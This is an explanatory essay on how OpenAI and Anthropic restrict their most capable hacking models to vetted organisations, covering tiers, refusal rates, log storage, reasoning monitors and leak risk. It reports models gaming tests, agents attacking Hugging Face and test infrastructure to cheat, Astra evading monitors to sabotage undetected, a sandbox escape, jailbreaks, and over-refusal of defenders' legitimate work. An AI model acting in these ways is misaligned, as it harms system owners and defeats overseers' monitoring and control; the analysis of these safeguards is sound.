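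People make different errors from AI models that read transcripts, and so do programs that check facts. If an agent says it issued a refund, a program that looks for the refund in the database is unaffected by how confidently the agent said so.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies let monitors read it. The reasoning can reveal things missing from the answer, such as a plan to satisfy a test without solving the problem. A reader who sees only the finished program might take the result for an honest mistake. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If written reasoning became less useful, monitors that depend on it would need more checks on what the model did, such as which files it changed and whether a payment arrived.

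## Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

An AI monitor cannot determine from the text of a request to break into a payment server whether the person asking works for the bank that owns it. This became a serious problem in 2026, when the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic became good enough at hacking to threaten well-protected systems. Both companies partly returned to the idea of a small trusted group, like the oracle team of 2012. Each company gives the public a version that refuses the most dangerous work, and gives organisations it has checked a version that does more of it.

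### The public and restricted versions

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

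According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a flaw is real by using it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's training, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and later checks. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts considered risky.

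According to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable, which paying customers can use, passes sensitive cyber and biology requests to a weaker Claude model. Claude Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking skills, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. It released Fable the same month with strong but imprecise filters.

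### How organisations qualify

OpenAI's vetting programme is called Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier adds staged attacks on systems the customer owns or has permission to test. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an identity-checking company, Persona, first verifies the applicant's business. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides which tier to allow. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a verified identity and a physical security key.

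OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue but had not done so by November, when its overview of the programme still listed reduced refusals on Astra for Red customers only.

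On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which Red customers need further approval to use. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI claims that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra doesn't refuse. So while OpenAI works on giving more people access to Astra, it has already given a smaller group a model it says is stronger on most cyber tasks.

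Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the conditions:

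- Defense Access is for organisations protecting their own systems, and for some individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer applications within days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and a review may take weeks. Individual researchers cannot apply.
- Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, but Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

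Anthropic tested the safeguards for the public and for the first two tiers with Claude Opus 5.5, a model in the class below Mythos. It had the model try ten simulated multistage attacks five times each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic still blocks a few things at that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies heavily on choosing the right customers and noticing misuse afterwards.

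### What the companies store and who reads it

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number with access | "Thousands" of professionals in Daybreak; the overview gives no figure for Red | About 200 organisations in June 2026, before the programme opened more widely |
| Vetting | Business verification, then OpenAI's own checks | Depends on the tier; the US government takes part at the top |
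| Storage | The Daybreak overview and onboarding guide give no period | 30 days by default, now possible in the customer's own cloud |
| Who reads the logs | Not stated in either guide | The customer, if it stores them; otherwise unclear |
| After a violation | Neither guide sets out penalties | Unclear |

OpenAI does not give Daybreak customers zero data retention automatically, but they can arrange it separately. Customers with zero data retention generally also need Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. The onboarding guide doesn't explain Private Safety Processing, but it is probably the automated pattern detection that OpenAI had previewed for customers whose text its staff may not read.

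OpenAI's rules forbid attacks without permission and work beyond the permission given. Withdrawing access would be the obvious penalty, but users who lose access may have trouble telling whether they were penalized or a technical fault occurred. In a forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reports losing access without explanation a day after being approved.

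Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers Mythos as well as Fable. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's prediction that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". In September Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without storage until the scheme for holding their own records was ready. In October it extended this exemption to the verification programme, for organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without storage.

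Until the scheme's first release in late November, some vetted organisations could therefore use Anthropic's most capable model with fewer blocks and no stored record. Nobody could search their past exchanges for an attack spread over several days. The oracle literature predicted that competition would push developers to loosen their controls. Customers' demands for privacy had a similar effect in this case.

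Under the new scheme, the customer also holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records from time to time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it sends the customer a detailed alert and also alerts Anthropic, which cannot see the data.

That works well if a thief is using a hospital's account, because the hospital's security staff can recognise work that isn't theirs. But if the security staff are responsible, the alert with the details goes to the suspects. Anthropic would then have to ask the customer for an explanation or act on the alert alone.

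### Vetted users compared with oracle operators

The provider learns through vetting which organisation is asking and what work it has permission to do. The provider needs to know this because a classifier that looks for hacking would flag most of what a Red customer does, so its flags would hardly help reviewers.

A better check would compare the agent's target with a list of systems the customer may test. It would flag a bank's agent that started probing a rival bank, even if every command looked like routine testing. The check would be factual, like looking for a promised refund in a database, but it would miss a customer who abused permission to test a client's system.

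But providers mostly approve organisations, while oracle operators are particular people. An organisation approved for Daybreak assigns access to its own staff, and OpenAI may know much less about the employee using the model than about the company. OpenAI does tell customers to name who will run their first project and who will review it. This comes close to the oracle arrangement, except that the reviewer works for the customer.

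The reviewer also has far more to read. Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. At an hour per flaw, reading the reports would take about 200 people four months, or roughly one person per partner, which is feasible. But the reports leave out most of what the agents did. If each flaw took one agent session that needed ten hours to read, reviewing those sessions in the same period would take about 2,000 people, not counting the sessions that found nothing.

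The reviewer also can't always check an output before anything happens, as an oracle's operators can. An agent testing a live system has already acted by the time someone reads the log. OpenAI tries to recover some of this control with a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops those that look unauthorised. Through the API, the task then stops. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. A careful user might catch a mistake this way, but a malicious one would approve the action.

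Vetting people also doesn't stop a model from overstepping its instructions. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker had told them to. OpenAI later simulated that test, giving its models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

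In a note added six days after release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. A trusted employee who reads only the agent's own favorable report would be unlikely to notice what the monitors had missed.

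### Wider access and stolen accounts

Anthropic's Glasswing group had about 50 members in April, and Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic added around 150 more in June. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product for businesses, and would soon be in partners' tools. After the October expansion, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams on 30 November (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

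The US government imposed the one large cut in access. According to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026), the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, citing national security. Two weeks later it let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5.

Each new organisation is another place from which access can leak. If each has a chance *q* per year of letting an outsider into its account, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is

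1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With an invented *q* of 1%, the chance is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. If better security cut *q* to 0.1%, the chance would fall to 18% for 200 organisations but would be about 86% for 2,000. To keep the risk steady, a company that admits ten times as many customers must cut *q* to about a tenth.

Between Glasswing's launch and its June expansion, members of a Discord group reportedly reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. Anthropic says that thieves have misused business customers' credentials and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

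OpenAI responds by making stolen passwords less useful. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place. By default, GPT-6 Cyber's API also accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has listed. These measures should stop someone who has only copied an API key, but not someone who has taken over a computer inside the customer's network.

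### The defenders outside

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with access can find flaws its competitors miss, and the AI companies choosing among these firms also want them as customers. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

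Both companies have responded with funding and wider eligibility. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and later launched a $35 million fund for open-source software. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and volunteer software maintainers. Subsidies help those who can't afford access, but the companies still choose who gets it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, which neither company's staff can do impartially.

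Defenders who are granted access may still find that the lower tiers refuse too many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly published models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and says it is working to reduce refusals on Blue as well. Anthropic points out that its public models can still review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in a customer's own source code.

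The researchers' complaint is strongest for attacks that open models can already carry out, because refusing to help defenders with those does little to slow attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only Astra or Mythos has, because restricting access to those can give defenders a head start. This was Anthropic's original argument for Glasswing, as it expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to reach the same level before long. The value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time, which the count of 129,000 flaws found does not measure.
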